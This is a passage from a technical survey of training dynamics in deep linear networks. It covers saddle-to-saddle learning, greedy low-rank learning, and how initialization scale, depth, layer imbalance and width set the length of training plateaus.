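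Their argument starts from how one small step changes the whole product $M$. Each layer contributes the error $M\Sigma - C$, multiplied on the left and on the right by products of weight matrices. In a wide network with starting weights of this size, those products begin close to the identity matrix and stay close to it for some time. Each of the $L$ layers then contributes the same amount, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the product by

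$$M \;\to\; M - \eta L\,(M\Sigma - C).$$

This is the update for a single layer with a learning rate $L$ times as large. Along principal component $j$, with variance $d_j$, the gap between the network and the best linear map shrinks by the factor $1 - \eta L d_j$ at every step. The labels affect where the weights end up but not this factor. In the example with two directions, such a network closes the gap ten times as fast along the high-variance direction. This would be true even if that direction predicted nothing, in which case the initial random weights along it would vanish first.

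Other things being equal, directions with higher variance are learned faster in both theories, but how much the labels matter depends on the starting weights. When these are small and balanced, the speed depends on $d\,s$, and a direction that predicts nothing about the labels is never learned. In a wide network with ordinary starting weights, the speed depends on $d$ alone.

The approximation gets worse as training goes on. In linear networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, Hacohen and Weinshall found that the products on the input side stayed near the identity throughout, while those on the output side began to move away from it shortly before accuracy on new data peaked. They also prove that the learning speed along each component still depends on its variance if only the input-side products stay near the identity. When they whitened the images, the order disappeared in linear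 networks, but nonlinear networks remained partly consistent in which examples they learned first.

### When the structure depends on context

A canary's colour is relevant to what it looks like but not to how it moves. A linear network can't make the effect of the item depend on the question, because it can only add the two effects together. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extended the theory to such cases with gated deep linear networks. These consist of several linear pathways, each with a gate that is open for some inputs and closed for others. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions, while each pathway trains much like a deep linear network on the examples for which its gate is open.

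The correlation that drives a pathway is an average over the whole data set, with the examples its gate shuts out counted as zeros. A pathway that is open for more examples of a common pattern therefore has a stronger mode and learns it faster. Little error then remains for other pathways to learn from. "The Neural Race Reduction" calls this a race and concludes that it favours representations shared by several tasks.

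The designer of a gated network chooses its gates, but in an ordinary network with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the weights determine the gates because each hidden unit either passes its input on unchanged or is off. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for gated networks with few pathways that reproduce the training of a ReLU network.

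The simplest test by Jarvis and colleagues has four points. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign, which no straight boundary can capture using those coordinates alone, but a third coordinate separates the classes by a distance of $2\Delta$. One candidate has a pathway for each class and uses the third coordinate, while the other has a pathway for each point. With the points at $(\pm1, \pm1, \pm\Delta)$, we can compare the candidates' initial speeds by hand. In a pathway open for both points of a class, the first two coordinates cancel and the strength is $2\Delta/4$. In a pathway open for one point, nothing cancels and the strength is $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The two strengths are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, which matches the crossover that Jarvis and colleagues calculate. Above and below this value, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units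 followed the loss curve of the faster candidate. The network therefore learns a nonlinear boundary when $\Delta$ is between 0 and about 0.82, even though a straight one would separate the classes.

Jarvis and colleagues' main task combines items with three contexts. Some output features depend only on the item, and three further blocks of features each apply in a single context. The researchers matched the ReLU network with a gated network that has one pathway open in every context and three pathways each open in two contexts. The common pathway learns the average over contexts, and the others learn what remains. Because a pathway open in two contexts also produces features that belong to neither context, the pathways have to cancel each other's errors. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. With four and five contexts, each contextual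 pathway was open in all contexts but one.

They also argue that this arrangement is the only one that fits, and the fastest that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can implement on this task. Most of the argument rests on a theorem that deleting a row or column of a matrix can't increase its largest singular value, so a pathway that uses fewer features can't learn faster. In the last step, they compare the two remaining arrangements by simulation, so the result is partly numerical.

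With a second hidden layer, the same kinds of pathway appeared, but their timing was less predictable. The loss curves varied over 100 runs, which the paper attributes to differences in when the network's directions aligned with those of the data. The common pathway aligned after about 500 passes through the data, and the contextual ones appeared only after about 12,000. The paper acknowledges that the method has a practical limit. A gated network with enough pathways can copy any ReLU network, but a gated network with very many pathways is as hard to understand as the original.

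## Training from random weights as a path between saddle points

Random starting weights do not line up with the target, so the mode equation describes their training only approximately. The plateaus have a more general explanation, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss surface has points of zero gradient for every group of modes a network could have learned. From small random weights, gradient flow passes close to some of these points in turn. It slows down near each one, which produces a plateau, and speeds up on the way to the next. Theorists have proved this whole sequence for some networks and only the first step for others.

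### Where the gradient vanishes

Take whitened inputs and any number of layers, and suppose that the gradient is zero for every layer. Multiplying the last layer's condition by $W_L^\top$ on the right, and the first layer's by $W_1^\top$ on the left, gives

$$(T - M)M^\top = 0, \qquad M^\top (T - M) = 0 .$$

So $TM^\top = MM^\top$ and $M^\top T = M^\top M$. Both right-hand sides are symmetric, and if the target's strengths are all different, this forces $M$ to have the same input and output directions as $T$. Each mode's learned strength then satisfies $m_k(s_k - m_k) = 0$, so the network has learned the mode completely or not at all. If $S$ is the set of learned modes, the loss above its constant is

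$$\tfrac12 \sum_{k \notin S} s_k^2 .$$

Once the network has learned the $k$ strongest modes, the remaining loss is therefore half the sum of the other squared singular values. The target with strengths 4, 2 and 1 has eight possible sets of learned modes.

| Modes learned | Loss | Near the path from small random weights? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | Yes, at the start |
| 1 only | 10 | No |
| 2 only | 8.5 | No |
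| 2 and 1 | 8 | No |
| 4 only | 2.5 | Yes |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | No |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| All three | 0 | Yes, at the end |

Only the last row is a minimum, and the other seven are saddles. As Wendin and Altafini describe, each row corresponds to an unbounded set of weight settings with the same loss, because doubling one layer and halving the next leaves the product unchanged.

### One escape, step by step

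Consider two layers with small random weights. As before, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are mode $k$'s weight vectors into and out of the hidden layer. While the product $M$ is negligible, the error is just $T$, and the training equations become

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = s_k b_k, \qquad \frac{db_k}{dt} = s_k a_k .$$

The sum $a_k + b_k$ grows like $e^{s_k t}$ and the difference $a_k - b_k$ shrinks like $e^{-s_k t}$. Before long, both vectors are close to $c_k e^{s_k t}$, where $c_k$ is half the sum of the two starting vectors. The part of $M$ that takes an input along $v_j$ to an output along $u_k$ is then about

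$$b_k \cdot a_j \approx (c_k \cdot c_j)\, e^{(s_k + s_j)t} .$$

The strongest mode's own entry grows fastest, at rate $2s_1$. Suppose the strengths are 4, 2 and 1 and every $c_k \cdot c_j$ is about $10^{-6}$ in size. When the top entry reaches 0.5, at $t = 1.64$, the next largest entries are 4 per cent of its size, and the second mode's own entry is 0.14 per cent. Starting from $10^{-12}$ instead lowers the 4 per cent to 0.12 per cent. A smaller start therefore brings the product closer to having a single mode by the time it is large enough to affect the loss.

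From there the network behaves almost like one with a single hidden unit. The top mode follows its logistic curve up to strength 4, the gradient nearly vanishes again, and the loss levels off near 2.5.

The first mode now occupies one direction, $r$, in the hidden layer. The weight vectors of a weaker mode $k$ each have a part along $r$ and a part at right angles to it. With $m_1 = s_1$ in the equations, the part along $r$ shrinks at a rate of at least $s_1 - s_k$, because it interferes with what the network has already learned. The part at right angles grows at rate $s_k$. Of the remaining modes, the second therefore grows fastest, along its own hidden direction, and the process repeats.

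If the network had learned the mode of strength 2 first, the strongest mode's weights would grow even along $r$, at rate $4 - 2 = 2$. A network with one hidden unit could therefore leave that point, and its minimum is the point where it has learned only the strongest mode. In general, the saddles on the path are the best solutions available to networks with one, two or three hidden units.

### Two layers, where the full sequence has a proof

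The calculation above relies on approximations that fail as the weights grow, so it doesn't prove that the path visits every saddle in order. Martin and colleagues prove that it does for two layers and whitened inputs, using a random start slightly different from the usual one. The second layer starts at zero, and the first is $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times a random matrix whose rows are orthogonal and have length one. The equations then have a closed-form solution, so one can take the limit $\rho \to 0$ directly. At time $t = \tau \ln(1/\rho)$, the product tends to the sum of all modes stronger than $1/(2\tau)$, provided that there are enough hidden units for them. For example, modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1 enter at $\tau = 1/8$, $1/4$ and $1/2$.

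They also show that for any fixed $\rho$ the product converges to the target or, in a narrower network, to as many of the target's strongest modes as the width allows. Both results hold with probability one over the random matrix.

Martin and colleagues treat the sequence as already known, crediting Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, among others. According to Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, the 2019 paper covers gradient flow when the loss compares the product with every entry of a known target, and in that case gradient flow learns solutions of gradually increasing rank. (The rank of a matrix is its number of modes with non-zero strength.) Martin and colleagues also cite the 2019 paper for the finding that the sequence survives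 in ordinary gradient descent if the steps are small. The results are limited by their starting weights, which Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, describe as very carefully chosen in this line of work.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues wanted a result for other losses too, such as the loss in matrix completion, where the training data give only some entries of a matrix and the network has to fill in the rest. In that problem, we have no fixed target whose modes we could list in advance. They consider any smooth convex loss $f(W)$ of a symmetric matrix $W = UU^\top$, where $U$ is square, so it doesn't limit the rank. The two-matrix product reduces to this case if we stack the two matrices into one.

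They compare gradient flow with an algorithm that they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from $W = 0$.
2. Find the direction in which adding a little to $W$ lowers the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of $-\nabla f(W)$.
3. Add a new column to $U$, consisting of a very small step in that direction.
4. Train all the columns by gradient descent until the gradient vanishes.
5. Stop if $W$ minimises the loss. Otherwise go back to step 2.

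When $f$ is half the squared distance to a target with positive eigenvalues, $-\nabla f(W)$ is the target minus $W$, so the algorithm learns the modes from strongest to weakest. For other losses, the direction chosen in step 2 depends on where the previous round ended, and step 4 may change columns that the network learned earlier.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows the first round of this algorithm as the starting weights shrink to zero. The proof requires the top eigenvalue of $-\nabla f(0)$ to be positive and larger than the next, and the starting matrix to keep a fixed share of its size along the top eigenvector as it shrinks. Ordinary random weights meet the second condition with probability one. If the first round ends at a minimum of the loss, gradient flow ends there too.

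They used this result to refute a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. Their counterexample is a 4×4 symmetric matrix with six known entries, two equal to 1 and four equal to 100. The missing entries can be filled in to give a rank-two matrix whose singular values sum to 400, or a rank-one matrix whose singular values sum to 20,002. Gradient flow from very small weights finds the rank-one matrix, so in this example training keeps the rank low even though this makes the sum of singular values larger.

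For the later rounds, their theorem also assumes that gradient flow comes close to a saddle that is the best nearby point of its rank, and that it arrives with a fixed share of its remaining displacement along the top escape direction. Gradient flow then leaves along the path of the algorithm's next round. Li and colleagues expect this condition to hold except in special cases, but they leave the justification to future work. Their experiments support it. They trained a two-layer factorisation on 30 per cent of the entries of a 20×20 matrix of rank three, with 20 random starts for each initialization scale, and the training path came closer to that of the greedy algorithm as the starting weights got smaller.

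More layers bring the path closer to the saddles. With two layers, by the time a mode of strength 4 is in place, a mode of strength 2 has grown from $m_0$ to about $\sqrt{m_0}$, for example from $10^{-6}$ to 0.001. With three or more layers, the weaker modes are still near their starting size at that point, because growth near zero is slower than exponential. Li and colleagues prove this for the first round, but only when the product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and the layers are balanced.

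### The first escape at any depth

Jacot and colleagues drop the assumption that the weights are balanced. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution, scale them all by a factor $\alpha$, and let $\alpha$ go to zero while the width stays fixed. When the weights don't shrink to zero, whether training starts near a saddle depends on both their size and the width. The loss can be any differentiable convex function of the product of the weight matrices, as long as the zero matrix doesn't minimise it.

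Let $G$ be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_L \cdots W_1$, evaluated at zero. For whitened data and squared loss, $G$ is the target matrix. Near the origin, the loss falls by approximately the sum of the entrywise products of $G$ and $W_L \cdots W_1$. For a given sum of squared weights, this decrease is largest when all layers have rank one and equal Frobenius norm, and together map the top input direction of $G$ to its top output direction through a single direction in each hidden layer. A network with one unit per hidden layer can achieve the same decrease, so extra width doesn't speed up the fastest escape from the origin.

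The theorem states that if the largest singular value of $G$ is unique, the random network's path converges to this kind of escape as $\alpha \to 0$. Timed from the moment of escape, the path tends to that of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers, so it comes close to a saddle where the product has rank one. With two or three layers, this happens with probability one. With four or more, Jacot and colleagues prove only that the probability is at least one half, because they can't rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

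A symmetry explains the figure of one half. Reversing the sign of every weight in one layer reverses the sign of the product of the weight matrices. Gaussian initialization is equally likely to produce either set of weights, so half of all sufficiently small random starts already have a lower loss than the origin. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it can't return to the origin from those starts.

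The other half probably escape as well. If a chain of three single weights with loss $(1 - abc)^2$ starts with $abc$ negative, all three weights shrink in size, but the differences between their squares stay constant. The smallest weight therefore reaches zero while the others are still nonzero. It then changes sign, the product becomes positive, and the loss falls. Training gets stuck only if two or more weights tie for the smallest size, which has probability zero. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that escape has probability one at every depth.

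They also conjecture that gradient flow then continues from saddle to saddle, with the $k$th stretch following a network of width $k$, until it reaches a minimum or the weights grow without limit, as they can under some other losses. To test this, they trained a network with four layers of weights and 100 units per hidden layer to complete a 10×10 matrix of rank three. The loss curve had three plateaus, one for each saddle they expected the path to visit. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies nonlinear networks and, like *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, concentrates on the first escape.

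### Diagonal networks, where learned weights can disappear

In a diagonal linear network, each input $x_i$ has its own chain of weights, and the output is the sum over the chains. With two layers, the output is $\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$. Each product $\beta_i = u_i v_i$ stays attached to its input, so no directions have to turn. Unlike the separate modes of an aligned network, however, the products affect one another when the inputs are correlated. The model is still simple enough for a complete analysis. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists Pesme and Flammarion (2023) among those who have rigorously established saddle-to-saddle dynamics for it.

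The following example shows why correlation matters. Let $x_2$ have variance 1 and let the correct output be $x_2$ itself. Let $x_1$ be $2x_2$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so that $x_1$ is a louder but noisy copy. If both weights in each chain start equal and positive, the equations are

$$\frac{d\beta_1}{dt} = 2\beta_1(2 - 5\beta_1 - 2\beta_2), \qquad \frac{d\beta_2}{dt} = 2\beta_2(1 - 2\beta_1 - \beta_2).$$

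Near zero, $\beta_1$ grows at rate 4 and $\beta_2$ at rate 2, so the network learns to use the noisy copy first. From a start of $10^{-6}$, $\beta_1$ is halfway to 0.4 at about $t = 3.2$, and the loss soon falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. By then the growth rate of $\beta_2$ has dropped to 0.4, because the noisy copy already explains most of the output. A long plateau follows, and $\beta_2$ reaches one half only near $t = 23$. As $\beta_2$ rises, the best value for $\beta_1$ falls, and in the end $\beta_1$ returns to zero and $\beta_2$ reaches 1.

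As the starting weights shrink to zero, a simple rule gives the whole path. Each coordinate has a running total of its negative gradient over time, and its product stays near zero until that total reaches a positive or negative threshold that depends on the logarithm of the starting size. The path then jumps to the point with the lowest loss at which every nonzero coordinate is at its threshold and has the same sign as its total. A coordinate that was nonzero earlier drops out if it is zero at the new point.

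So when inputs are correlated, a network does not always learn by only adding components. The number of coordinates in use can stay the same from one saddle to the next, as in this example, or fall. The detour also depends on the architecture. If the first layer connected every input to every hidden unit, the target would be a single-row matrix, which has only one mode, so no saddle would lie between the origin and the minimum.

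### What is missing for deep networks

None of the works above proves the complete sequence for networks with three or more layers and ordinary random weights. Jacot and colleagues name two obstacles. One is that the weights could in principle reach the second saddle with no component along the next escape direction. The random start makes it almost certain that the weights near the origin have some component along the fastest escape direction, but training has reshaped them by the time they reach the second saddle. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would remove this problem, but it would also change the training algorithm.

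The other obstacle arises only with more than two layers. At the origin of a deep network, all derivatives of the loss below order $L$ vanish, so the leading term is a single polynomial of degree $L$. At the next saddle, the loss curves upwards quadratically along directions that disturb the first mode, but it is flat to high order along directions that would start the second. The proof for the origin doesn't carry over directly to this mixture.

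There is also no proof that training always reaches the target. Wendin and Altafini report that every gradient-flow path converges to a point of zero gradient, so each path ends at a global minimum or a saddle. In two-layer networks, the saddles have a direction of negative curvature, and Li and colleagues prove for the symmetric case that training from a random start has zero probability of ending at one. Deeper networks also have the non-strict saddles described earlier, which lack such a direction, and Wendin and Altafini note that the avoidance result may not hold for them. If training ended at a non-strict saddle, the product of the weight matrices would have lower rank than the target. When Jacot and colleagues wrote in 2021, convergence to the minimum had been proved for some deep networks but not in general.

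Recent work has narrowed the gap only slightly. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study later saddles in deep networks at which some hidden units have incoming and outgoing weights that are all zero. They prove that gradient flow started close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights remain small and settle on a direction. This result covers part of what happens after training reaches a saddle, but they assume that training reaches it. They observed the move to the next saddle only in experiments and describe the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem. Their theorem also does not cover the later stages of a deep linear network, because their networks have a single output and a linear network with one output has only one mode to learn.

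The two-layer proof by Martin and colleagues relies on a closed-form solution that requires whitened inputs. They point out that with other inputs, the order of learning may depend on the path training takes as well as on the data.

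## What sets the length of each stage, and when stages disappear

The proofs in the previous section let the starting weights shrink to zero. A real network starts from nonzero weights, so its plateaus have finite length, and sometimes there are no plateaus. The equation for a single aligned mode shows how plateau length depends on the size of the starting weights, the number of layers and the balance between layers. Width, step size, noise and weight decay affect plateau length largely through these quantities.

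### Smaller starting weights

In a two-layer network, a mode reaches half strength after a time of about $\ln(s/m_0)/(2s)$. Dividing the starting strength $m_0$ by 1,000 adds about $3.45/s$ to this time, so weak modes are delayed the most. For the target with strengths 4, 2 and 1, lowering $m_0$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the half-times from 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45 to 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. The gaps between them roughly double, but each mode takes as long as before to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength.

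This is enough to turn the slowdowns into plateaus. Pauses of 0.9 and 1.6 units now separate the drops, and the loss levels off near 2.5 and again near 0.5.

Large starting weights have the opposite effect. If every mode starts at 0.5, the strongest reaches half strength at time 0.24 and the middle one at 0.27, while the weakest has already reached half strength at the start. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *A Network Perspective on Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, show the same contrast in a network with five layers of weights, which also converged faster when it started far from the origin.

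How small the weights must be depends on how close the strengths are. Suppose one mode is $r$ times as strong as another of strength $s$, and we want the stronger to reach 90 per cent before the weaker reaches 10. For small $m_0$, the two-layer formula then requires

$$m_0 \le s \cdot r^{-1/(r-1)} \cdot 9^{-(r+1)/(r-1)} .$$

For $r = 2$ the limit is about $0.0007\,s$. For $r = 1.1$ it is about $3.5 \times 10^{-21}\,s$, which is smaller than anyone would use in practice. A two-layer network with realistic starting weights can therefore separate only modes of clearly different strength.

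The starting scale has a similar effect on trained classifiers. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) varied it in linear, ReLU and convolutional networks, some of them trained on images. Accuracy often rose early, fell, and recovered much later. Smaller starting weights pulled these phases further apart in time, while with larger ones accuracy usually rose more steadily. But a small scale was not enough to produce the fall and recovery, since a linear classifier with one layer of weights didn't show them however it was initialized.

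### More layers

Suppose a balanced mode has the same weight $w$ in each of $L$ layers, so that $m = w^L$. The gradient for one weight is the error times the product of the other $L-1$ weights, which gives $dw/dt = w^{L-1}(s - w^L)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = L\,w^{L-1}\,\frac{dw}{dt} = L\,(s-m)\,m^{2-2/L} .$$

With $L = 2$ this is the logistic equation again. Near zero, the strength grows at a relative rate of $L\,s\,m^{1-2/L}$. With two layers the rate is $2s$ whatever the value of $m$, so growth is exponential from the start. With three or more, the rate is itself close to zero while $m$ is small. The mode stays near its starting strength for most of the wait and then shoots up. Replacing $s - m$ by $s$ and integrating gives a waiting time of about

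$$t_{\text{wait}} \approx \frac{m_0^{-(L-2)/L}}{(L-2)\,s} \qquad (L > 2).$$

With three layers and $m_0 = 0.001$, the wait is $10/s$, or about 2.5, 5 and 10 units of time for the three modes. The exact half-times are slightly shorter because the formula includes time for growth beyond the target.

| Target strength | Half-time, two layers | Half-time, three layers | 10–90% width, two layers | 10–90% width, three layers |
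|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 2.37 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 4.66 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 9.14 | 2.20 | 2.01 |

Adding a third layer lengthens the waits and shortens the drops, especially for strong modes. The duration of a drop is proportional to $s^{-(2-2/L)}$, where $s$ is the strength of the mode and $L$ is the number of layers. This is $1/s$ for two layers and $s^{-4/3}$ for three.

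Depth also makes the wait far more sensitive to the starting strength $m_0$. Dividing $m_0$ by 1,000 adds a fixed delay in a two-layer network but multiplies the waits by ten in a three-layer one, to 25, 50 and 100. If we fix the size $\alpha$ of each weight instead of the strength of the product, then $m_0 = \alpha^L$ and the wait becomes $\alpha^{-(L-2)}/((L-2)s)$ for $L > 2$. For weights of 0.1 and a mode of strength 1, the wait is about 10 units with three layers, 50 with four and 333 with five, compared with 2.3 with two. Jacot and colleagues find the same dependence on $\alpha$ for random starting weights, with the time to escape the origin of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for two layers and $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for more.

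In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) used the mode equation to study how small $m_0$ must be for two modes to be learned in separate stages. They call learning incremental if, at some moment, the stronger mode has nearly reached its target while the weaker is still below a small fraction of its own. They prove upper and lower bounds on the largest $m_0$ for which this happens. With two layers, the bounds shrink exponentially as the ratio $r$ of the stronger mode's strength to the weaker's approaches 1. With $L \ge 3$ layers, they shrink only like $(r-1)^{L/(L-2)}$, which is $(r-1)^3$ for three layers and $(r-1)^2$ for four.

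The difference is very large in numbers. With the 10 and 90 per cent marks from above and a weaker mode of strength 1, integrating the equation gives these limits on $m_0$:

| Ratio of strengths | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000075 | 0.0044 |
| 1.2 | $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.00056 |
| 1.1 | $3.5 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.000092 |

For the last row, each weight in a three-layer network can start as large as 0.045, but in a two-layer network it must start below $10^{-10}$. Gissin and colleagues conclude that deeper models can learn incrementally from realistic starting weights. They also trained several larger models, including matrix factorisations and convolutional linear networks for classification, and saw incremental learning in all of them.

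Their theorem assumes that every mode has the same starting value $m_0$, and this assumption matters more in deeper networks. In a three-layer network, a mode of strength 1 catches up with one of strength 2 if its $m_0$ is eight times as large, which requires weights only twice as large. In a two-layer network where the stronger mode starts at $10^{-6}$, the weaker mode's $m_0$ would have to be about 700 times as large. More layers therefore separate the stages more clearly, but chance differences at the start can more easily change their order.

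### Unequal layers

So far both layers have started with weights of the same size. Return to a single mode in a two-layer network, with weight $a$ in the first layer and $b$ in the second. Its strength $m = ab$ changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)(s - m)$, and the imbalance $\lambda = a^2 - b^2$ stays constant under gradient flow. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2$, we can eliminate the separate weights:

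$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4m^2}\;(s - m) .$$

When $\lambda = 0$ and $m$ is positive, the square root is $2m$ and the equation is logistic. When $|\lambda|$ is much larger than $2s$, the square root stays close to $|\lambda|$ throughout, and the equation becomes $dm/dt = |\lambda|(s-m)$, which describes a one-layer network learning $|\lambda|$ times as fast. The gap $s-m$ then shrinks at the same exponential rate in every mode, so the modes are not learned one after another and there is no plateau.

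A small imbalance has a milder effect and acts like a balanced start of strength $|\lambda|/4$. If the mode starts at $m = 0$ with $|\lambda|$ much smaller than $s$, it initially grows as $\frac{|\lambda|}{2}\sinh(2st)$, which soon becomes $\frac{|\lambda|}{4}e^{2st}$. The half-times below are for modes that start at $m = 0$ with one weight equal to zero.

| Imbalance $\lvert\lambda\rvert$ | Strength 4 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
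|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Theorists call training lazy when the network's internal directions stay nearly fixed, and rich when they change substantially. They often measure this with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. In lazy training the kernel hardly changes. In a very unbalanced mode, the large weight barely moves, and the small one changes to fit the data until its square is about $s^2/|\lambda|$.

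Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the full matrix equations for two-layer networks in which $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1 W_1^\top = \lambda I$. They assume whitened inputs and exactly as many hidden units as the smaller of the input and output dimensions, but the weights need not start aligned. When they do, each mode follows a curve that tends to the logistic one as $\lambda$ goes to zero and to $1 - e^{-|\lambda|t}$ as $|\lambda|$ grows. After training on a hierarchical data set of living things, balanced networks represented the hierarchy in both layers, whatever the size of their initial weights. In very unbalanced networks, the layer with larger weights represented all items as equally different, while the other layer still represented the hierarchy, but at a much smaller scale.

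The same work points out that imbalance helps when the target changes sign after training. A balanced network has $a = b$, so its strength $ab$ can't become negative, and gradient flow takes it to the saddle at zero. With $\lambda \neq 0$, the square root in the equation doesn't vanish at $m = 0$, so the network passes through zero to the new target. In simulations, rounding errors eventually let balanced networks escape the saddle, but only after a very long delay.

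Large imbalance does not always remove the wait. The layer with large weights stays nearly fixed, so it must already cover the directions that the target depends on. If this is the first layer and it has fewer hidden units than inputs, it passes on only some input directions, which may not include the ones that the target depends on.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, work this out for a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\,w^\top x$, where $a$ is the second layer's weight and the vector $w$ must also turn towards the target's input direction. With equal learning rates, the strength follows the equation above, except that $s$ is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and that direction. If the second layer is much larger, $w$ turns almost at once and the strength then rises exponentially. If the first layer is much larger, the network quickly fits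 what it can in its starting direction, then plateaus while $w$ turns slowly, with the cosine growing at a rate of at most $s^2/|\lambda|$. For $s = 1$ and an imbalance of 10, fitting proceeds at a rate of 10 and turning at a rate of at most 0.1, so greater imbalance means a longer plateau.

Dominé and colleagues find such delays in wider networks too. A network with fewer outputs than inputs trains lazily if its second-layer weights are much larger than its first-layer weights, but is delayed if they are much smaller. The reverse holds for networks with more outputs than inputs. If there are enough hidden units to match both the inputs and the outputs, imbalance in either direction makes training lazy.

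Whether a network is balanced depends on its layers' learning rates as well as their weights. Kunin and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves the difference between the two layers' squared weights, each multiplied by the other layer's learning rate. Layers that start with equal weights are therefore unbalanced if their learning rates differ. The paper concludes that fast rich learning needs balance in linear networks, whereas a larger last layer can speed it up in ReLU networks. This happens because the larger last layer makes the first layer's directions turn quickly, which changes the set of inputs that activate each unit.

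### Wider networks

With a single hidden unit, a small product $ab$ requires at least one small weight. With many hidden units, a mode has a vector $a_k$ of weights into the hidden layer and a vector $b_k$ of weights out of it, and its strength is $m_k = a_k \cdot b_k$. Two large random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the strength can be small even when both vectors are large. The mode then grows at a rate of roughly $(\|a_k\|^2 + \|b_k\|^2)(s_k - m_k)$ from the start of training. Wide networks can therefore be lazy even when the weights in their layers are equally large.

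To find the boundary, Jacot and colleagues gave every weight a variance of $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is now the width of the hidden layers. They considered only $\gamma \geq 1 - 1/L$, because with smaller values the starting output grows without limit as the network widens. They then compared the distance from the starting weights to the nearest global minimum with the distance to the nearest saddle.

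Two layers are enough to see where the threshold comes from. The first layer maps an input of length 1 to a hidden vector of length about $w^{(1-\gamma)/2}$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, this length grows with width, and the second layer needs to change by only about $w^{-(1-\gamma)/2}$ to produce an output of ordinary size, so a minimum is very close to the initial weights. The saddle at the origin, where all the weights are zero, is at a distance of about $w^{(1-\gamma)/2}$, the total size of the initial weights. With a width of 10,000 and $\gamma = 1/2$, the minimum is at a distance of order 0.1 and the saddle at a distance of order 10. With $\gamma = 2$ and the same width, the saddle is at a distance of order 0.01, while the minimum is at a distance of order 1 whatever the width. At $\gamma = 1$, neither distance changes with width.

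Below the threshold, every mode of a wide network learns at a rate of about $L\,w^{(1-\gamma)(L-1)}$, which is 200 in the example with $\gamma = 1/2$. In the limit of infinite width, the network trains like a single matrix apart from this change of speed, much as in Hacohen and Weinshall's analysis. Above the threshold, the plateaus lengthen with width. For two layers, the extra wait is about $(\gamma-1)\ln w/(2s)$.

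Jacot and colleagues tested this with four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, each started ten times. Below the threshold, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially in the two wider networks. At $\gamma = 1$, the plateaus were about the same length at widths 100 and 1,000, and above the threshold they grew longer. They also trained networks to complete a 30×30 matrix of rank one from 20 per cent of its entries. Below the threshold, the learned matrix had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than zeros would. Well above it, the error on those entries was close to zero. The slow start helped in this task because only a low-rank solution could recover the missing entries.

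Common initializations don't fit this scheme exactly. LeCun initialization gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. In a two-layer network with 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, a mode's vector into the hidden layer then has a squared length of about 100, and its vector out of the hidden layer has a squared length of about 1. Every mode starts learning at a rate near 101, so the network is well inside the lazy regime.

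Dominé and colleagues argue that their solutions apply to such networks, because the entries of $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ approach those of a multiple of the identity as all the layers widen in proportion. But this holds only for individual entries, not for the eigenvalues. In one of their examples, where the layers have 160, 80 and 120 units, the average eigenvalue of $W_1W_1^\top$ is 1, but by random-matrix theory the eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Widening all the layers in proportion doesn't narrow this range. Different directions in the hidden layer therefore have quite different imbalances, and a single $\lambda$ describes only their average.

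### Step size and noise

The finite steps of real training have little effect on the order of learning as long as training remains stable. Gissin and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer network with steps smaller than a fixed fraction of $1/s_1$, the limit on $m_0$ still shrinks exponentially as the two strengths approach each other.

However, finite steps slowly erode imbalance. Suppose the output is too large by $e$, so that a step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ to $a - \eta e b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta e a$. Squaring and subtracting, the cross terms cancel and

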